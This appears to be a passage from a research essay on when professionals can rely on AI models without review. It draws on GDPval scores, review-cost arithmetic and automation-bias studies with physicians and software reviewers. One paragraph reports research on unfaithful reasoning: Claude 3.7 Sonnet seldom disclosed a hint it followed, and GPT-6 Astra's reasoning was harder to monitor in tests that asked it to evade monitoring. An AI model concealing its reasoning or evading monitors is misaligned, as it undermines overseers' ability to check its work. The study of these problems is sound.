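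The ratings are good evidence that a model can write this kind of sentence about as well as a busy physician. They don't show how many of the 99 sentences contained an error that could hurt someone, which a colleague reading an unchecked sentence needs to know. Without the examples, the model repeatedly presented chronic conditions as new complaints and attributed old test results to the current visit. The examples made these errors much rarer but did not eliminate them.

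### GDPval

OpenAI built the GDPval test to compare models with professionals on office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and other experts reviewed each task at least three times. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished piece of work. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans as examples.

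OpenAI used 220 of the tasks for grading. Experts from the same occupation saw the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work. A comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding wasn't perfect, since xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts agreed on a comparison 71% of the time. Competent people can disagree about which of two sound reports is better, so the disagreements aren't necessarily errors, but they make a small difference in scores weak evidence of a difference in quality.

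In the original results, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives the latest such figures: 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Later scores use models as the judges. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) lists results on GDPval-AA v2, a version of the test run by Artificial Analysis. It gives Elo ratings, which predict how often one competitor will beat another from the gap between their ratings. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, human experts' work rates roughly 1,000. GPT-5.5 has 1,494, so on the usual Elo formula the judge models should prefer its work to the expert's about 95% of the time, compared with 84.9% on OpenAI's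 own test. The two tests may differ in more than their judges, but the older figures are a better guide to what professionals think of a model's work.

### What review costs

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional saves by trying the model once. Their formula matches the earlier one for checking an output and redoing failed work by hand, with the model's own time added:

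T = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the time the model takes, R the time for the review, w the share of tasks on which the model's work beats the professional's, and H the time the task takes by hand. On the 220 tasks H averaged 404 minutes and R 109 minutes. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the professional, so M was about 4.5 minutes, and its w was 39.0%. This gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working by hand.

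The table extends the calculation to higher scores, with M held at its value for GPT-5. GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% includes ties, which is appropriate for an office that would accept work as good as a professional's.

| What the professional does | Minutes per task | Speed compared with working by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 404 | 1 |
| Reviews, and accepts 39.0% of the model's work | 360 | 1.12 |
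| Reviews, and accepts 84.9% | 174 | 2.3 |
| Reviews, and accepts everything | 113.5 | 3.6 |
| Uses the model's work without review | 4.5 | 90 |

Once the model is good, review takes up nearly all the remaining time. Even a model that never failed would make the professional only 3.6 times as fast if somebody still spent 109 minutes checking its work. The colleague argument is about whether that review is needed, and people find it tempting because without the review the professional would be 90 times as fast.

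However, the formula includes time to review the model's work but not the professional's, which Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge somebody would often review too. If a supervisor also spent 109 minutes reviewing every human deliverable, the work by hand would take 513 minutes. A model whose work passes 84.9% of the time would then reduce the total to about 191 minutes, or 2.7 times as fast. Many workplaces check a colleague's work before acting on it, at least when the work takes seven hours and goes to a client, so the argument fits quick, informal answers better than reports.

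Patwardhan and colleagues also calculate that asking GPT-5 again after each failure raises the speed to 1.39 times that of working by hand. This assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success. If the model fails at the same tasks every time, each further attempt at those tasks adds another 113 minutes.

None of these figures accounts for the harm a serious mistake can do. OpenAI asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losses. About 29% of the ratings called the work bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that called it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so at most about 1.8% of its work was catastrophic. A model could win 85% of comparisons and still produce catastrophic work more often than the professionals it beats, so comparing the model to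 a fallible colleague requires the same figure for the professionals, which OpenAI didn't collect.

Models score much lower on tests where they have to find information themselves. GDPval requests contain the full context, and when OpenAI cut them to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out what was missing. GPT-5.4, which matches or beats professionals on 83.0% of GDPval tasks, was also tested on BankerToolBench, which covers junior investment bankers' work. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* reports that the bankers considered none of the outputs from nine models fit to send to a client. They thought 41% needed major rework and 27% were unusable. A junior banker's first draft might not be fit to send either, so this is weaker evidence against comparing a model to a fallible colleague than it seems.

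In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test that sets models assignments with a default limit of eight hours. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance task in which the model has to search about 2,000 files on a company takeover. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 12%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law. Safety filters that block some cybersecurity and biology tasks lowered the overall scores, but they don't explain the zeros in law.

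### What justifies relying on an adviser

Philosophers have long disagreed about why we are entitled to believe what other people tell us. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), held that our only reason is our experience that witnesses of a certain kind are usually right. Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe others, and that we may trust a speaker until we have a reason not to.

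A model can meet Hume's condition for trust, since anyone can count how often it is right. Reid's default of trust is harder to extend to a model because it rests on people's general tendency to say what they believe, and a model that produces a plausible birthday for a stranger does not have that tendency. An office that buys a new model therefore has no reason to trust it before collecting a record of its accuracy.

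Few doctors have counted how often the haematologist they consult is right. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists the evidence a layperson can use to judge an expert: the expert's arguments, whether other experts agree, what qualified people think of the expert, signs of bias, and the expert's past record. A hospital has already used most of these by the time it hires a haematologist. The doctor who consults her can then rely on her licence and references, which stand in for thousands of answers that other people observed.

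Experiments on advice suggest that instinct is a poor substitute for such evidence. In *Advice taking in decision making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's, and that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Findings on advice from programs are mixed. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had seen a forecasting program make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even when the program was more accurate. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people followed the same advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. A doctor may therefore distrust a model because she saw it fail last week, or trust it because she hasn't yet seen it fail, but both are weak reasons.

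### Errors in unexpected places

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that people's errors are predictable in a way that models' errors are not. People make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge and when they are tired, and someone who makes one mistake in calculus is likely to make another. A model's mistakes are spread more evenly over easy and hard questions.

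If this is right, checking a model's work takes more effort than checking the work of a colleague with the same error rate. A consultant who reviews a junior doctor's letter can skip the address and check the drug doses. If a model wrote the letter, and it gets addresses wrong as often as doses, she has to read everything or accept that some errors will get through.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found partial support for this comparison. The models they tested did worse on questions that people find hard, as a person would, but still made mistakes on even the easiest ones. On GDPval, models also did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer.

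Newer models seem to fail in more ordinary ways. In AA-Briefcase, a test whose projects are spread over thousands of emails, messages and data files, Claude Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that weaker models miss relevant files or produce unusable work, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that only emerge from combining several sources. Such omissions sound much more like a hurried junior colleague's mistakes than like the advice to eat rocks from the chatbot in Schneier and Sanders' essay, but a reviewer is also far more likely to overlook them.

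### Confidence and explanations

A good colleague says when she isn't sure, and this alone can justify treating her differently from a model with the same error rate. Suppose the haematologist and the model each get 3% of questions wrong. The haematologist answers "I'd look that up" to 10% of the questions, and those contain two thirds of her errors. Only 1 in 90 of her other answers is wrong, or 1.1%. The model's answers all sound equally sure, so the doctor has to treat each one as having a 3% chance of being wrong. In the earlier example, trusting an answer made sense only if its chance of being wrong was below about 1.8%. The doctor should therefore act on the haematologist's confident answers but look up all of the model's.

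People don't judge well on their own how much to trust a model's answer. In experiments reported in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025), participants overestimated how often a model's answers were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* tested models on law and finance questions, including GPT-5 Pro, which did best, and found that handling uncertainty was a consistent weakness.

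People also misjudge their own accuracy, as the lawyers did when they thought they had found 75% of the documents. The gap between a model and a colleague can also close. Steyvers and colleagues found that participants judged the accuracy of an answer better when its wording reflected the model's internal confidence. If a model flagged its doubtful answers as well as the haematologist does, the same arithmetic would justify the same trust in the rest.

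Frank Ng, a retired chief executive, argues in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard that a reviewer can ask a human colleague how she reached a figure, while a model's explanation is just another generated output. It may describe a believable route to the answer that the model didn't take. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. The problem isn't clearly solved in more recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring.

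People don't reliably explain their own thinking either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes experiments in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that had little to do with what had influenced them. A colleague's explanation is useful mostly because it contains things someone else can check, such as a page number or a calculation. A model can supply those too, and the software around it can keep a record that doesn't depend on the model's own account. Golchini and colleagues, for instance, logged which notes GPT-4o requested for each summary. A log like that can show that the model never opened the patient's heart scan, whatever explanation it gives, but not how it interpreted the notes it did open.

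### A new version every few months

A haematologist who was reliable last year is probably reliable this year, but a model's supplier may have replaced it in that time. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 eleven weeks later and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after that. The hallucination rate on OpenAI's internal test fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for Astra. A change that large shows that one version's record is a poor guide to the next version's performance. Even when the average improves, performance on one hospital's questions can get worse.

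A department that asks a model ten questions a week and checks every answer would need 15 weeks to collect the 149 consecutive correct answers that rule out an error rate above 2%. By then the supplier might have released a new version of the model.

Models are easier to retest than colleagues, who would not agree to sit the same exam every eight weeks. A hospital can save those 149 questions with their correct answers and run them all on the new version in an afternoon. If the supplier lets customers stay on an old version, the hospital can also finish testing before it switches. An office that keeps test questions can therefore manage the reset, which would otherwise be a serious objection.

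### Nobody to answer for the advice

Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), argues that a person who tells you something provides evidence and also takes responsibility for its being true, which is part of your reason to believe her. On this view, a model's answer is closer to a thermometer reading, which can be good evidence even though nobody has vouched for it. Ng concludes that when a model prepares the work, only the reviewer is accountable, whereas previously both the preparer and the reviewer were.

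People rely on thermometers, and hospitals act on results from automatic blood analyzers, though neither device can take responsibility for an error. If the question is only how likely an answer is to be right, responsibility matters only as far as it affects that probability. It does somewhat, because a haematologist who could lose her licence has a reason to hold back when she is unsure. Responsibility also affects who bears the damage, since an injured patient can bring a claim against her or her employer.

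A laboratory calibrates a hospital's blood analyzer, and a named person is responsible for the results. The hospital can arrange the same for a model. It can't sensibly tell the doctor who asks the question that the model is as good as a colleague while leaving her with all the responsibility. Lawyers are already in a similar position, since their professional rules hold them responsible for work they delegate.

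### One error, thousands of users

Suppose doctors at 1,000 hospitals ask the same question. If each asks a local specialist, and each specialist independently has a 3% chance of being wrong, about 30 hospitals will receive a wrong answer, usually between 20 and 40. If they all ask one model that also has a 3% chance of being wrong and gives everyone the same answer, the expected number of wrong answers is still 30, but there is a 97% chance that no hospital receives one and a 3% chance that all 1,000 do.

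If a model and human colleagues make mistakes equally often, a single patient faces the same risk from either. The model is riskier for a regulator or an insurer because it can repeat an error across many patients at once, and 1,000 simultaneous errors may do more than 1,000 times the damage of one, for example if the treatment for the resulting complication runs out. A second opinion also loses much of its value when both doctors use the same model. Another specialist has a good chance of discovering the first one's mistake, but another doctor using the same model may get the same mistake again, and even different models share some of their errors.

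Specialists aren't fully independent either, since they learn from the same textbooks and can all follow the same outdated guideline. A shared error is also practical to fix, because someone can correct it for everybody at once. GPT-5 put black squares into over half of the PDF files it made for GDPval, a mistake that 1,000 professionals would be unlikely to all make. OpenAI eliminated the squares by adding instructions to the request that made the model inspect its files. That worked because the squares were visible, whereas a wrong threshold for a heart rhythm could circulate for months before anyone noticed.

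### Earning a colleague's standing

Trusting a model like a colleague would be hard to justify in general, because nobody can test it on everything, but it can be justified for one defined task. For example, a hospital might want its doctors to rely, without checking, on a model's answers about when to stop blood thinners before a planned operation.

The hospital would start with questions its doctors have asked, including easy ones, since a model can fail on those too. The model and a haematologist would each answer them. Other specialists would then grade the answers without knowing who wrote them, and rate how much harm each error could do. This would supply the figure for severe human errors that GDPval lacks. It would also show whether the answers the model hedges are the ones it gets wrong.

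The number of test questions needed depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. For a decision that can cause a stroke, the break-even error rate was about 0.2%, so the hospital would need around 1,500 correct answers in a row instead of 149. No haematologist has ever been asked for that, but haematologists have passed examinations and worked for years under supervision, and their colleagues would notice if their patients kept bleeding.

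After the test, the hospital would have to keep the same version of the model or put the questions to the new version before switching. The software would need to record which passage of the guideline the model used. A named haematologist would be responsible for the service, check a random sample of its answers every week, and be able to reach every doctor who had received a wrong answer. It would then be hard to defend trusting the haematologist but not the model on this task. A question about when to restart the blood thinner after the operation would need a separate test.

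## How well do professionals catch a model's errors?

The hospital examples so far assumed a reviewer who catches 60% of the wrong letters, and whether review is worthwhile depends on that rate. To measure it, researchers must know which outputs are wrong, so in many experiments they plant the errors themselves and count how many the professionals accept.

### A heart-sound system that got worse

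Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 German-speaking physicians each classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The physicians read beforehand that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had set its recommendations by hand. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture shown with each heart sound also came from a different recording, which was an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning.

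With the system's recommendations, the physicians classified 81.5% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58.3% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so they caught 58.3% of the errors there. That is close to the 60% in the earlier examples, but there were only two possible answers, so random guessing would have caught half. Half of the physicians gave their own answer before they saw the recommendation, and the accuracy of those first answers did not decline, so the later recordings weren't harder.

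In the first block, the physicians scored 81.5%, while the system alone would have scored 90%. They lowered the score by overruling correct recommendations. They must have rejected at least 9.5% of the correct ones, or about 21% if they caught every error.

After the experiment, 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a change. The physicians' confidence in their own first judgments was measurably lower by the third block, but their trust in the system was not measurably lower until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians who had read about the 96% accuracy doubted themselves before they doubted the system.

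More than a third of the participants were final-year medical students, though experience made no difference to the results. A real system's accuracy would rarely fall from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and a slower decline might be even harder to notice. But a physician in a clinic can examine the patient, whereas the participants had only a recording and a few basic facts.

### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

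Automation bias can develop out of sensible habits. A reviewer checks a system's first few answers and finds them right. Further checks take effort and nearly always confirm the answer, so the reviewer checks less and eventually accepts the system's answers without looking at the evidence.

Dratsch and colleagues reproduced this sequence in a 2023 study, which the review *Augmentation or erosion* calls the clearest experimental estimate of the bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category based on how suspicious it looked. They believed that a new AI product had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The researchers made the first ten correct to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

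*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller test. Nine readers looked at 20 scans of brain arteries, once with AI marks and once without. The AI wrongly marked some harmless variations as aneurysms, which are bulges that can burst. The table compares readings with wrong advice to readings with correct advice for mammograms, and to readings with no advice for brain scans.

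| Readers | Right in the comparison readings | Right when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans, inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Brain scans, moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Brain scans, very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies. In the brain scan study, it seems to have removed the effect completely, but each of those percentages comes from only 30 readings. The very experienced mammogram readers still got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

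Automation bias also includes missing what a system leaves out. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some with an aid that announced events they had to respond to. When the aid failed to announce an event that the instruments showed, students with the aid missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. A physician checking a model-written discharge letter for false statements could likewise miss an omitted allergy.

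Anchoring can mislead even a reviewer who doesn't trust the system. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Participants started from a number they knew was irrelevant and adjusted too little. A physician who sees a model's diagnosis first may look for findings that fit it, find some, and stop before considering the alternatives.

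An AI suggestion can also make a reviewer look more closely. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that some radiology residents changed the category they had assigned to a mammogram because the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked. Those who changed only their confidence mostly did so because they trusted the AI over their own first judgment, and they may not have looked at the image again.

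People miss more errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), asked people to find tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. After many images without a tool, people give up sooner. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* shows a similar difference among radiologists. The radiologists read a set with far more cancers than ordinary screening. They detected a markedly larger share of those cancers than the original screening had, but they also raised more false alarms. They knew they were in a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

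In the heart-sound experiment, half of the recommendations were wrong, and in the mammogram study, 30% of those after the first ten were. Other things being equal, a hospital whose model gets 3% of its letters wrong should therefore expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of the errors than the participants did. The effect also reduces the benefit of a better model. In the earlier example with 10 wrong letters in 1,000, 6 get through instead of 4 if the catch rate falls from 60% to 40%.

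Over the years, reviewers can lose the skill they need to catch errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem among people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the ordinary work and leave the operator to watch for failures, a task people do badly over long periods. Failures are usually hard cases, and the operator has to handle them without daily practice at the ordinary work. Reviewers of drafts face the same problem, and a junior lawyer who has only corrected a model's contracts may never develop the skill.

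Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs that doctors lose skill after working with AI in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI for spotting growths in the bowel, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in which patients came for examination could explain part of the drop. In *Chest auscultation*, Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026) propose that doctors who use smart stethoscopes keep comparing the machine's interpretation with what they hear themselves. This could plausibly preserve their skill, but the essay does not test it.

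### Physicians with wrong advice from a language model

Classifying a mammogram or a heart sound produces only a short answer. A language model also gives reasons, and those reasons could help a physician find a mistake or make the mistake more convincing.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with the usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

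Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with altered recommendations scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the score on those cases fell by about 28 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and in 76.1% with the altered ones.

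A 20-hour course did not fully protect these physicians from ChatGPT's errors. The trial doesn't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether physicians did worse with partly wrong advice than they would have with none.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* compares physicians' accuracy before and after they saw answers from a language model system. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the system's answer with its citations and could change their own. The system's errors were its own, which makes them more realistic than planted ones. The physicians got 70.8% right alone and 82.6% after seeing the system's answer. Across 736 decisions, they changed 110 wrong answers to right and 23 right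 answers to wrong.

In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that no citation supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. These numbers are small, and nobody assigned the citations at random, so an answer that was persuasive for other reasons may also have made its citations look better. The results still suggest that the most dangerous errors are those with a source that seems to fit, and the guideline system from the earlier example could easily make such errors.

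### When a person and a model do better together

The dermatology physicians did better with the system even though it made 23 of their answers wrong, and most studies find a similar improvement. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports the averages. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, and by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, and the loss was greatest in tasks that involved a decision. Adding the AI helped on average when the person alone was more accurate, but adding the person made the results worse when the AI alone was more accurate.

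In most trials with language models, people using the model have not clearly outperformed the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed up to six cases in an hour. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a later trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians did better with AI advice than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

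A short calculation shows why a good model is hard to improve by review. Let ρ again be the share of outputs that are right and η the catch rate, and let φ be the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. In a task with two possible answers, rejecting a wrong output makes it right and rejecting a right one makes it wrong. Review then raises accuracy only if

(1 − ρ)η > ρφ.

With ρ = 0.9, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors can reject at most 6.7% of the correct outputs without making the results worse. The heart-sound physicians rejected at least 9.5% in the first block. With ρ = 0.97 the limit is 1.9%, so a reviewer with the same catch rate who overrules one correct answer in fifty makes the results slightly worse. The calculation applies to judgments where the reviewer has no better source than her own opinion. With a discharge letter, a reviewer who doubts a sentence can check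 it against the record and leave it alone if it is right.

Review can still work well where the model is usually right and the reviewer knows the field. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without a model. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 12 of those the pathologist's result met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The trial reports this as 0.2% of all readings, which is low partly because the model was seldom wrong. As a share of the model's errors, it is 10%. More errors than that may have got through, because a pathologist who would have been wrong anyway does not count as harmed. Still, results improved with the model more often than they worsened, and the 10% rate is far better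 than the mammogram results.

Cardiologists have also reviewed AI drafts without any visible loss of quality. Buzby (2026), in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*, reports on the AI ECHO INSIGHT trial, in which cardiologists checked draft interpretations of heart ultrasound scans without knowing whether a person or software had written them. The AI interpretations were noninferior, meaning they were not worse by more than a margin set in advance. Reviewers who don't know that a draft came from a machine can't defer to it for that reason, but the draft can still anchor their judgment. The result concerns average quality and doesn't show what share of the bad drafts the cardiologists caught.

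### What happened when one company doubled its output

The people in these experiments had time set aside for the task. In an office, the number of outputs can grow much faster than the number of reviewers.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before somebody merges it into the shared code. The company reached the target after ten months, when AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

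| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

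The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of people who reviewed them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. If the earlier percentages apply to the same starting months as the totals, the number with a reviewer's written comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people closely examined more code than before, but the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

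The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month before and after, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This looks like a limit on how much code a person can read carefully in a month. Reviewers may still have read the code they approved without comment, since a good small change may not need one and an AI reviewer may already have pointed out the obvious problems. But the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61.

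He and colleagues found that reviewers gave AI-written changes at least as much attention as others. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review. They drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. The decline in review therefore seems to come from the volume of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in open-source AI projects on GitHub. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. Among contributors the study calls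 fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

Two common measures of quality changed little at the software company. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, meaning changes that undo an earlier change, declined slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because if half of the new code had been broken, developers would have had to revert it.

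Neither the merge rate nor the revert rate can show that the code is as good as before. The merge rate measures how many changes passed review, and review had become easier to pass. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and finds undoing that change easier than patching it. The revert rate therefore leaves out unnoticed faults, security holes and code that is hard to maintain, and it also falls when the total number of changes grows quickly. He and colleagues also looked for follow-up repairs. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to start a bug fix than a new feature in the same collection of code, but the data did not show whether a fix concerned that change.

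The reverts may also have stayed flat because human reviewers had never prevented many of them. In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015), Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect. Review also teaches colleagues how the code works. If that was its main benefit here, the harm from losing it would appear only later, when somebody has to repair code that no person has read.

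### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

One possible remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers commit to their own answer before seeing the model's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar interventions, called cognitive forcing. People followed wrong AI recommendations less often with these interventions than when they received a recommendation with an explanation. However, they rated the most effective designs least favorably.

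The heart-sound experiment tested the same idea on physicians, and answering first did not help. In the last block, the 24 who gave their own answer before seeing the recommendation were right in 52.1% of cases, compared with 64.6% for the 24 who saw the recommendation first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI advice helped physicians whether they saw it first or as a second opinion. The dermatology physicians also committed to an answer before seeing the system's, but they gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers. Deciding first stops reviewers from starting with the model's answer, but they can still abandon a correct answer after seeing the model's.

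It also takes nearly as long as doing the work without the model, so it is impractical for most letters and reports. It may suit short, serious decisions because it records each disagreement, which an office could then send to a second reviewer.

### Marking doubtful answers

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians were given ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green, yellow or red light. The rating was averaged across three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

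This trial provides the best evidence for any of the remedies, but the effect could be anywhere from negligible to large. It tested the benchmark figure and the light together, so it can't show which helped. The light also depends on the other models detecting the error. If they make the same mistake, the physician sees a wrong answer with a green light, which may be worse than no light. A hospital would need to know how often that happens with real errors, which may be harder to detect than planted ones.

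The evidence that explanations help is weaker than the evidence for warnings. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that physicians' accuracy in radiology rose by 5.0 percentage points with a model's ordinary output and by 2.5 points with a list of possible diagnoses, but neither gain was distinguishable from zero. *AI Consilium* summarises a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and pictures explaining the recommendations did not prevent the drop.

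### Planting errors on purpose

Airport screeners rarely see a real weapon, so the software on many X-ray machines adds fictitious ones to the images of passengers' bags and gives the screener immediate feedback. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people keep detecting targets when these became rare again.

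A hospital could plant errors by changing the dose in a few draft letters, as long as the software stops any altered letter that the reviewer approves. The hospital could then calculate a catch rate, which it can't do from its ordinary log. If reviewers caught 18 of 30 planted errors, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 75%. The estimate applies only to errors like those planted. A wrong dose is easy to insert and fairly easy to spot, while an omitted diagnosis may be neither. The evidence for planting errors also comes from searching images, which is a different task from reading letters.

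### Limiting the caseload

In a 2006 study of about 2,500 code reviews at the network company Cisco, the software company SmartBear, which sold a code review tool, found that reviewers caught fewer defects per line when they went faster or read more at a time. SmartBear recommended reviewing no more than 400 lines at a time and stopping after at most 90 minutes. But nobody assigned the pace at random, so reviewers may have gone quickly through code that had few defects anyway.

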